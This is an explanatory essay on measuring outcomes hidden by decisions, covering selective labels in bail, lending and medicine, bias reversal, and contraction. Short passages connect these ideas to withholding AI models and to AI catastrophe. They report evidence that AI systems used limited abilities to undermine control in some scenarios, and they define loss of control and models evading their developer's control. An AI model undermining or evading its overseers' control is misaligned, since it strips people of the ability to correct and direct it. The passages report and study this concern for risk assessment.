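# Measuring AI harms whose outcomes are never observed, from hidden bail outcomes to catastrophes without precedent

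## Why an outcome can be missing

People usually measure a harm by counting cases of it. Hospitals count infections, banks count defaults, and forecasters can check their predictions against the counts. Counting doesn't work when the outcome that would reveal the harm is missing. If a court keeps a defendant in jail until trial, it never learns whether that person would have come back if released. Similarly, a company that decides an AI system is too dangerous to release never finds out what the release would have done.

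Researchers who study the fairness of computer-assisted decisions encountered the problem of missing outcomes in courts and lending, and they have precise terms for it. These terms are easiest to learn from the example of a bail hearing, but they start to fit less well when applied to the release of a powerful AI model.

### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature alone or must deposit cash first. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomized trial held there. In a random share of hearings, the judge received scores from a formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

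Let D be the judge's decision, with D = 0 for release on a signature and D = 1 for cash bail. Let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the defendant misses court and Y = 0 if not. Each defendant has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome that would follow release on a signature, and Y(1) is the outcome that would follow cash bail. The court can record only one of them, because the judge makes only one decision. If she demands cash, the court may observe Y(1) but can never observe Y(0).

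In the hearings where the judge did not see the scores, 705 of 943 defendants were released on a signature and 238 faced cash bail, so Y(0) is missing for about one defendant in four.

A label is the recorded outcome for one case, such as a court's entry that a defendant did or did not appear. Ground truth is the real outcome against which someone could check a prediction. The two are nearly the same for a missed court date, but they can differ for "committed a new crime" because courts record arrests and charges, and some crimes lead to neither.

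In Dane County, a defendant assigned cash bail (D = 1) can still miss court, because some defendants pay and go free, so Y(1) is not known in advance. Lending is simpler. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an applicant who is denied a loan has a known outcome under that decision, so only Y(0) is difficult to determine.

### The release of an AI model

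An AI developer can be in the same position as the judge. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that the hacking abilities of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could, without safeguards, make cyberattacks of all kinds more frequent and more destructive. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Willison, a software developer who quoted the announcement on his blog, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

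In this notation, Anthropic chose D = 1. Y(0) equals 1 if a general release that April would have led to a specified large harm, but nobody observed the value of Y(0).

The company changed course within three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the public launch in June of Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and sensitive questions about biology. The outcome of that launch does not supply the missing Y(0), which is what would have happened after an April release without those safeguards, before the Glasswing partners had had much time to repair anything.

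As D'Amour explains, writing Y(0) for a case assumes that decisions in other cases don't affect its outcome. That is probably true of two defendants who have never met, but it may not be true of two AI models, because withholding the first gives defenders more time, which changes what releasing the second would do.

Y(1) also can't be assumed to be zero for a model. A developer that withholds a system from the public can still use it internally, and people with limited access can still misuse it. No clerk records the label, there is no agreed date by which the harm must have appeared, and there is only one case, whereas Dane County had hundreds. Developers still make release decisions despite these gaps. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared models not yet released were too unsafe.

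### Identification, confounders and overlap

Suppose a county wants to know what share of all defendants would miss court if every one of them left on a signature. That share is the sum of two parts:

Pr(Y(0) = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 and D = 0) + Pr(Y(0) = 1 and D = 1)

The records supply the first part but not the second, which could be anything from zero (if every defendant who faced cash bail would have appeared) to about 25%, the whole share who faced it. Another million hearings of the same kind would make the first part very precise but would not narrow the range for the second. Statisticians say that the share is not identified. A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix its value. When a quantity is not identified, the data may still give bounds, the lowest and highest values it could have. Here the bounds are about 25 percentage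 points apart.

The same dataset can identify the answer to one question but not another. Ben-Michael and colleagues could use their trial to identify the difference between judges' error rates with and without the scores, but not either rate itself.

Assuming that defendants who faced cash bail would have behaved like released defendants with similar files can underestimate the failure rate, because the judge may have used information that isn't in the files. In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical files. At the hearing, the judge learns that 60 of them have a relative who will drive them to court, and she releases those 60 on a signature. Six of them miss court. Of the 40 who face cash bail, 16 would have missed court if released. The recorded failure rate for people with this file is 10%, but it would have been 22% if the judge had released everyone.

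The relative with the car is an unmeasured confounder: it influenced both the decision and the outcome but is absent from the data. Unmeasured confounders are common wherever a person makes the decision. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a physician who sees a test result in real time, while the prediction model has only the medical records. D'Amour calls these unrecorded inputs "intangibles". Because of them, even careful matching on the information in the file cannot be trusted to recover Y(0).

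Borrowing outcomes from similar cases also requires overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome. With X for the recorded facts, Pr(D = 0 | X = x) must be above zero for every x that occurs. The hundred defendants above satisfy this condition, since people with their file had a 60% chance of release, but the estimate still failed. In other settings, overlap itself fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) notes that New Hampshire may bar pre-trial release for people arrested for murder. If no such defendant is ever released, there is no record of what any of them does after release. A prediction model trained on released defendants will still produce a number for them by extrapolating from people charged with other offenses. A developer that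 withholds every AI model above some level of danger creates the same kind of gap in the data.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how much depends on these two conditions. When a judge sees more than the file, the paper derives only bounds, a result called partial identification. To get exact values, it adds the assumptions that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing and that the chance of seeing an outcome never falls below some fixed minimum, a condition called strict overlap.

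### Four situations

"The outcome is missing" can describe quite different predicaments, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

In the bail hearing, a decision hid the outcome. D'Amour met an everyday version of this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a small-loans company that wanted to automate its lending. When the loan officers had approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but when they had refused someone the software would have approved, there was no loan to look up. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name. More data from the same officers would not have helped him unless it included a few loans to people they would normally turn down.

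Sometimes the record is complete but contains something other than the outcome of interest. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of a health service that wants to know how much care each patient needs but may have data only on what each patient's care cost. Cost is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome. A sick patient who cannot get to a doctor costs little and will look healthy in the data. Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment for such cases, the "Oracle Test", in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries remain. Any remaining worries are about the proxy itself, so a more accurate model would not remove them. Nor can anyone use new data to check how well the proxy matches the outcome, because the new data lack the outcome too.

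An outcome can also be possible but too rare to have turned up yet. A small clinic might give a drug to 200 patients and see no severe reactions. If the drug causes one in every 10,000 patients, the clinic had a 98% chance of seeing none. A perfectly safe drug would have produced the same record. No decision hid any outcomes, and every label is correct. The clinic needs data from more patients, although more data did not solve the loans company's problem.

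In the last situation, no comparable case has ever existed. For example, the first homeowner to fill her walls with a newly invented foam may want to know what it will do after fifty years. No wall has held the foam that long, so she cannot find out by collecting a larger sample. She could heat a piece in an oven to age it quickly, but the result would only be a proxy. She could also look at older foams, but she would have to judge whether they are similar enough to count, and she cannot settle that with data on the new foam. If the older foams do count, her problem is an ordinary one of small samples and rare failures.

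These situations can combine. A county that wants to measure new crimes can't observe whether the people it detained would have committed any if released, and for the people it did release, it has only re-arrests as a proxy.

### AI catastrophes

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm that an AI system causes or enables, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. The two kinds relevant here are misuse, in which people use an AI system for a cyberattack or to make and spread a biological weapon, and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might cede control passively, as well as lose it to systems that actively undermine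 it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers mostly the same risks, includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). The term applies when a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This threshold is low compared with mass death, so an event could meet it and still resemble events that insurers and police already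 know.

Kinds of catastrophe also differ in how close the available evidence comes to the catastrophe itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, criminals and state-linked groups already used AI in their cyber operations. Its evidence on biological weapons was weaker. Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices. On loss of control, the Singapore document of August 2026 cites AI systems that use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and it treats this as evidence about components, not about full loss of control. For risks that depend on future abilities, the *International AI Safety Report* relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma": they may act early on measures that turn out not to work, or wait for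 proof and be exposed in the meantime.

An unprecedented catastrophe may be an extreme case of an outcome hidden by a decision, or it may be a different problem. On the first view, a withheld model resembles a defendant who faced cash bail. It has a Y(0) that a decision hid, and developers have released other models whose aftermath anyone can study. The fairness researchers' methods then apply, although the revealing cases are few and less dangerous than the one in question. But those methods estimate hidden outcomes from cases where the decision went the other way, and some released defendants did miss court. If no released model resembles the withheld one, and none has ever caused the harm in question, it is unclear what evidence the methods could use.

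## How past decisions hide outcomes and distort fairness measurements

Courts, lenders and hospitals have some outcomes to work with because they release, approve or test many people, but those people are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* presented this mainly as a difficulty in comparing a prediction model with a judge, similar to the small-loans company's difficulty in comparing software with its loan officers. The missing outcomes also affect the model's training.

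### What a model learns from released defendants

A county that trains a model on past cases wants to know Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant with recorded facts X would miss court if released. As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, the model instead estimates how often people fail when a human expert has already judged them a good risk. Here that is Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), the failure rate among defendants with those facts whom a judge chose to release. The two probabilities can differ when an unmeasured confounder, such as having a relative who can drive the defendant to court, affects both the judge's decision and the outcome.

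Researchers in other fields faced this problem long before 2017. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman studied wages, which surveys can record only for people with jobs, and he corrected for the missing data by modelling who has a job. Lenders estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which they call "reject inference". Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so nobody can check the results of a cheaper test on the rest.

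A recent medical example shows how large the error can be. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. All the training patients had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test, and the models learned to predict which of them would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

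The models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients. The researchers then tested them on 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had needed a stent, so the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the following 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance and means that patients the models rated safer tended to have more events.

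Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to the doctors' reasons for testing. Doctors usually order an invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease. A model whose only input is the ECG will learn that association, although it doesn't hold for patients whose doctors found nothing alarming.

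The change of outcome, from stents to cardiac events, could explain part of the drop, but it less easily explains the differences between models tested on the same outcome. The researchers trained separate models for different heart conditions at a hospital in Chongqing, then applied them all to the same untested patients and compared their predictions with the same 30-day outcome. Models for three overlapping categories of heart attack scored from 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

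An evaluation confined to labelled cases can miss such failures. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the calls it investigates. In a partly simulated version of the data, the researchers had workers screen out many calls, always correctly. A model trained on the remaining cases performed well when tested on similar cases. Its errors appeared only when the test also included the calls that workers had confidently screened out.

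As a remedy, the researchers treated a decision as a label wherever workers almost always made the same one. This made little difference in the real data, where workers had seldom been that confident about screening out a call. The method also relies on experts being right when they agree.

### Why a harsher judge can make a group look safer

Suppose two groups of defendants, A and B, each contain 1,000 people with identical files, and in each group 300 people would fail to appear if released. The judge releases everyone in group A. She holds group B to a stricter standard and releases only 500 of its members, using what she notices at the hearing to pick the safer ones. Of those 500, 100 fail to appear.

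The court's records then show a failure rate of 30% for group A and 20% for group B, although the two groups have the same true risk. The missing failures are among the 500 people she detained, 200 of whom (40%) would not have come back. If a county trained a model on these records and released everyone with a predicted risk below 25%, it would release all of group B and nobody in group A.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal" and prove that, under certain conditions, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more a model trained on their decisions favors that group. This contradicts the common assumption that the model will copy the prejudice. In the example, a still harsher judge might release only 300 members of group B, of whom 30 fail, and the recorded failure rate would drop to 10%.

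Their proof carries over to bail in one line. Let μ(x) be the true failure rate for people with file x, let U be the amount by which the judge's extra information raises or lowers one person's risk, and let c be the highest risk she will accept. Then:

recorded failure rate at x = μ(x) + average of U among people with U ≤ c − μ(x)

A lower c for group B removes the people with the highest U from the record, so the average falls while μ(x) stays the same.

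The result occurs only when outcomes depend on the decision, the cutoff is stricter or looser for one group, and the judge has information that is missing from the data. Without that extra information, the result disappears. If the judge had picked the 500 members of group B by lottery, about 150 would have failed and the recorded failure rate would have been 30%, the same as group A's.

The judge's prejudice does pass into the model if the county trains it to predict her decisions instead, and group B then looks worse because she detained half of it. The same happens if the county counts every detained person as a failure, which gives group B a failure rate of 60%. De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy carries a milder form of this risk because it fills in labels from decisions on which experts agree, and they may agree because they share a prejudice.

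Rambachan and Roth illustrated both effects with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk program from 2008 to 2013. The missing outcome was whether someone carried contraband, which police learn only by searching. The researchers took records of people whom officers had searched and deleted some of the results to simulate officers with different degrees of bias. They then trained models without the officers' stated reasons for the stops. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on the remaining search results placed fewer African Americans in the half it rated riskier. Models trained to predict who was searched, or trained on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

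The simulation used bias of a known form, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real models reverse a bias. The theory also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and the result can fail if the model isn't given each person's group. A reversal also doesn't make the model accurate, since Group B benefits from an estimate of 20% that is ten points too low.

### Which fairness measures need the missing outcomes

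Only some measures of fairness can detect unequal treatment from the records. Demographic parity means that the groups receive the favorable decision at the same rate. Checking it requires no outcomes, so the court can see immediately that it released 100% of group A and 50% of group B.

Equal opportunity means that people who would appear in court if released have the same chance of release in each group. Group B contains 700 such people, and the judge released 400 of them, or 57%, compared with 100% in group A. The false positive rate is the share of these same people whom she wrongly detained, which is 43% in group B and zero in group A. Calculating either measure requires knowing how many of the 500 detained people would have appeared.

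| Measure | True value, group A | True value, group B | Calculated from released people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released (demographic parity) | 100% | 50% | Needs no outcomes, only a count of decisions |
| Failure rate if everyone were released | 30% | 30% | 30% and 20% |
| Share released among people who would appear (equal opportunity) | 100% | 57% | 100% and 100% |
| Share detained among people who would appear (false positive rate) | 0% | 43% | 0% and 0% |

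The last two rows are the most misleading. Among released people, everyone who would appear in court was released. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that an equal-opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero, however unfair the decisions were.

Filling the gaps with a model's predictions doesn't necessarily help. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when the measure is the difference between two groups' outcome rates, the error from filling in depends on the share of people turned down in each group and the average prediction error for those people. A model trained on released members of group B would predict a 20% failure rate for the detained half, whose true rate is 40%. Underestimating the rate by 20 points for half the group lowers the group's estimated rate by 10 points, from the true 30% back to the misleading 20%. Nobody in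 group A was detained, so group A has no prediction error to offset this.

### When a model chooses its own training data

If a county uses the model to decide whom to release, those decisions determine which outcomes the county will see next. The new outcomes can correct some of the model's mistakes. Under the 25% rule, the county would release all of group B, 30% would fail, and the next model would use the right figure. But if the model overestimates a group's risk, the county detains its members and sees no new outcomes that could correct the estimate.

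In their companion paper, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine this loop. They build on earlier work about models that change the population they describe, for example when a lender's refusals affect people's credit. That work showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, but it assumed that every outcome becomes visible.

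Their counterexample requires no change in the population. A lender has two kinds of applicant, coded x = −1 (90% of them) and x = 1 (10%), and everyone would repay. The lender's model gives each applicant the score θx, where θ is an adjustable number between 0 and some maximum B, and approves scores of zero or more. With full data, the best choice is θ = 0, which approves everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, only the applicants with x = 1 receive loans. They all repay, which is evidence for a larger θ, so retraining pushes θ to B, as far from the best choice as the model allows. The lender's repayment record is perfect even though it refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

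Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely improved on retraining with the latest accepted applicants. A more cautious method came closest to a lender that could see every outcome. It set limits on how refused applicants might have behaved and planned for the worst case within those limits. But the limits depend on how sharply repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, which a lender cannot learn from data on accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

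The study of long-term fairness shows how measuring only accepted applicants can hide a gap between groups. In its simulated lending market, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default, and stays the same after a refusal. Three existing methods for limiting unfairness or other unwanted effects tried to reduce the gap in equal opportunity, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates for people who would repay. They calculated it from accepted applicants only, all of whom had been approved, so the measured gap was always zero. The true gaps ended at 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a lender that ignored fairness.

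The researchers' method predicts the missing outcomes and penalizes lending policies under which refused applicants look too different from accepted ones. It reduced the average gap to 0.03, about as low as the 0.05 achieved by a comparison method that could use every outcome. But the lender earned less. It started with 1,000 units and finished with about 1,250, compared with about 1,630 for the lenders with large gaps. In a simulation of school admissions, the method reduced the gap only to 0.12, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for methods without the hidden outcomes. Full access to the outcomes did no better than 0.12.

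The method works partly by making loans that a profit-seeking lender would refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that deploying a policy to learn from it may be infeasible when the consequences are severe. *The Selective Labels Problem* had proposed contraction, which uses existing differences between decision-makers instead of new experiments.

### When the label measures something else

Even if a court released everyone, it would still have only arrests as a proxy for crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term "label bias" for systematic differences between a proxy and the true outcome. Random errors would mostly add noise, but arrests also depend on where police patrol, so some errors are systematic.

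Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but police catch half of all offenses in the first person's neighborhood and a quarter in the second's. The arrests then suggest that the first person committed about four offenses and the second about eight. If past behavior is a guide, the second person is more likely to offend again, but the first may be more likely to be arrested again. Using neighborhood to improve a model's arrest predictions can therefore make its crime predictions worse.

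Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county to test how leaving neighborhood out of a model affects its predictions of crime. They had data on later arrests but none on later offenses, so they simulated the offenses under a range of assumptions about how neighborhood relates to crime. Leaving neighborhood out improved the predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

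Researchers were able to check the proxy in a case from health care. US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients whose complex needs call for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's future health costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores.

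Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and at that cutoff Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

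The researchers found the bias because they could compare the algorithm's scores with better measures of the same patients' health, including chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. By one measure, this version removed more than 80% of the bias.

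Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also repeated their experiment on the health data, using recorded outcomes instead of simulated offenses, although the public version of the dataset is a synthetic copy made to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all the available information and one without past spending or demographic facts such as race. At every program size, the model with less information identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

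Even this check had a limit, because a chronic disease is recorded only after diagnosis, and people with poor access to care may go undiagnosed. It still reflected medical need much better than spending did. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone cannot distinguish a biased label from a real difference between groups, though comparison with other health outcomes sometimes can.

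Where the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small subset of cases and using those to test the proxy. For example, a hospital could examine a few hundred patients thoroughly. Dangerous-capability tests are also proxies, but they can't be tested this way because no AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe.

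## Using differences between decision-makers to recover hidden outcomes

One judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the records of lenient judges show what happened after release to some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

### Why judge assignment resembles an experiment

New York City comes close to this arrangement. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) describe how a supervising judge at each county courthouse assigns bail judges to rotating day and night shifts. Most defendants see a judge shortly after arrest, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms, so police officers and lawyers can hardly predict which judge a defendant will see.

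The rotation isn't completely random, because judges can request particular shifts and some shifts bring in riskier defendants. So the researchers compared only judges who had worked the same courtroom, shift and weekday in the same month. Within those groups, defendants' charges and criminal histories were almost unrelated to how lenient their judge was. But being assigned a judge whose release rate was one percentage point higher raised a defendant's chance of release by about one percentage point.

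Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge releases 70. Because the cases were assigned at random, roughly the same number of people in each group would miss court if everyone went free. The groups are also roughly alike in ways the files don't record, such as how many defendants have a relative who can drive them to court. Economists call this a natural experiment. It shows what happens when 20 more people from a comparable group go free, but not what any particular detained person would have done.

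### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this setting to compare an algorithm with a judge. The question is whether fewer people would miss court if the algorithm chose whom to release and released the same share as the strict judge, 70%. The method, contraction, has four steps:

1. Take the judge with the highest release rate. Here she heard 100 cases and released 90 people, 18 of whom missed court.
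2. Rank those 90 people by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest until the target release rate is reached. A 70% target means 30 detentions, and the judge has already made 10, so the algorithm removes 20.
4. Count the failures among the 70 people left and divide by the whole caseload of 100. If 10 of the 20 people removed had missed court, 8 failures remain, and the rate is 8%.

If 12 of the 70 people the strict judge released missed court, her rate is 12%, and the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

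Contraction only adds detentions, and the court already knows what the additional people detained did when they were released. If they had been detained, they could not have missed court, so the method never requires guessing a hidden outcome.

The comparison is fair only if the caseloads are similar. If the lenient judge worked shifts with safer defendants, the algorithm would look better than it is. Both caseloads also have to be large, because a gap between 8 and 12 failures in 100 cases could easily be luck.

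The method also requires enough overlap between the people the lenient judge detained and those the algorithm would detain. The 10 people she detained stay detained, whatever their scores. An algorithm working alone might have released four of them and detained four others. The 8% would then be the result of decisions by both the judge and the algorithm. If she had good reasons for those detentions that aren't in the files, the method credits the algorithm with her insight. The problem shrinks as more of her 10 fall among the 30 people the algorithm considers riskiest.

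Even with unlimited data, contraction can only evaluate release rates up to that of the most lenient judge, which is 90% in this example. Evaluating a 95% rate would require outcomes for people whom even she detained. If she had released only half her defendants, the limit would be 50%, and if no judge had ever released anyone, contraction would be impossible.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, then trained a prediction model on four-fifths of the rest and tested it on the other fifth. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race. New York law required bail judges to consider only flight risk, so "crime" in the study's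 main results means missing a court date.

Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. The judges and the model disagreed most about the defendants the model scored as riskiest. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

The judges might have misjudged the risk these defendants posed, or they might have recognized it and still been reluctant to jail anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to tell these explanations apart. If judges rank people correctly and differ only in how much risk they will accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

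The researchers sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of those extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The second fifth had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. The researchers then simulated detaining the same extra number of the people released by the most lenient judges, in order of a model's predicted risk, and missed court dates fell by 20.1%. Detaining people in this order achieved the 9.9% reduction with an increase of only 2.8 percentage points in the detention rate.

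The study is better known for a simulation in which the model ranks every defendant and makes every decision. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% at the same crime rate. Unlike contraction, this simulation releases some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files, so these figures depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

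The simulation also assumes that judges follow the model every time. Kleinberg and colleagues note that only a pilot could show the effect on real decisions, since judges might override the model and make its decisions better or worse. The Dane County trial measured that kind of effect for a different set of scores.

A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties gave smaller gains. Crime, which in this analysis included re-arrests, fell by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing fell by 24.5% at the same crime rate.

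### What judges see and the data omit

Estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar files, can be too optimistic because of unmeasured confounders. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos, which judges can see but the files omit. If tattoos predict crime and judges detain every young defendant who has one, a policy of releasing all young defendants would look much safer than it is.

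In one of several tests for such private information, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden danger, the predictions would have been too low, but they were about right. The researchers also checked whether a judge's release rate rose when her defendants were safer than their files suggested, and found no such pattern.

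In another test, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges by predicting whom they would release, then released defendants in order of that prediction. The model used only the information in the files, yet it outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. The factors that led judges to depart from their usual practice, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, seem to have made their decisions worse.

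These tests make large hidden differences less likely but can't exclude them, so the researchers also calculated a worst case, in which everyone detained by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court if released. In that case the simulation kept 58.3% of its reduction in crime and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving cuts of roughly 14% and 18%. Much of the gain remains because it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are on record.

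Judges may also care about things other than missed court dates. In the simulation, ranking people by flight risk also reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of the jail population, compared with 88.9% under the judges, but the researchers found that other versions of the ranking could reduce racial disparities while still lowering crime. The researchers chose bail partly because its legal purpose is narrow. Sentencing also involves retribution and remorse, so a better prediction of reoffending would not show that judges sentence badly.

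### Judges as an instrumental variable

Contraction evaluates an existing algorithm, whereas *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses judge assignment to train a new one. It treats the judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. This requires that judges differ in whom they release, that their assignment is unrelated to defendants' hidden characteristics, and that the choice of judge affects the recorded label only through the release decision.

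Let R = 1 if a defendant is released and 0 if not, and let Z stand for the judge. Chen and colleagues show that, under one further assumption, the hidden failure rate for people with file X is:

Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X) = Cov(R × Y, Z | X) / Cov(R, Z | X)

Cov is covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. With only two judges, the formula becomes the difference in their failures per defendant divided by the difference in their release rates. If all the defendants in the example have identical files, the result is (18% − 12%) / (90% − 70%) = 30%.

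If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would release and 20 more, the formula's 30% is the failure rate among those 20. They are riskier than average because both judges release the people who seem safest first. The failure rate for the whole caseload can be at most 28%, because 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed court and she detained only 10 others who might have done the same.

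The further assumption rules this out by requiring that, among people with the same file, hidden risk is unrelated to how much a change of judge would alter someone's chance of release. This is true if the file contains everything relevant to the outcome, or if hidden facts raise or lower the chance of release by the same amount before every judge. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is often implausible, and they prove that the formula fails without it. For cases where the assumption doesn't hold, they derive bounds on the failure rate and train a model to minimize its worst possible error within those bounds.

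They tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of loans the officers would have refused. Reweighting the remaining loans to match the recorded facts of all applicants did about as well as making no correction. The new methods' advantage grew as the officers relied more on hidden information. The worst-case version did better than the exact version even in simulations designed to satisfy the extra assumption, perhaps because the exact version has to estimate a ratio, and such estimates are often unstable. Real lending could still violate the conditions that the simulations met by design, for instance if a bank sends difficult applications to its most experienced staff.

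### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge in the rotation released everyone, her records would show the true failure rate. Arnold and colleagues call such a judge "supremely lenient". New York has none, so they estimate the failure rate her records would show. They plot each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people that judge released, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

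In the two-judge example, 12 of the strict judge's 70 released defendants missed court (17.1%), as did 18 of the lenient judge's 90 (20%). Plotting these rates against the judges' release rates and extending the line to full release gives 21.4%. Unlike the 30% above, this rate is possible for the whole caseload. It implies that about a third of the lenient judge's 10 detainees would have missed court if released.

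The researchers wanted these estimates to measure discrimination. A group's average failure rate is enough to calculate equal opportunity, even if nobody knows which detained people would have appeared. For group B in the earlier example, an extrapolated failure rate of 30% would recover the true figure of 57%, which can't be calculated from the released defendants' records alone.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. After adjusting for court and time, they found that the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. They then calculated how much of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential outcome, using three ways of fitting the line.

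| Method of extrapolation | Estimated failure rate at full release, white defendants | Estimated failure rate at full release, Black defendants | Release gap between defendants with the same potential outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
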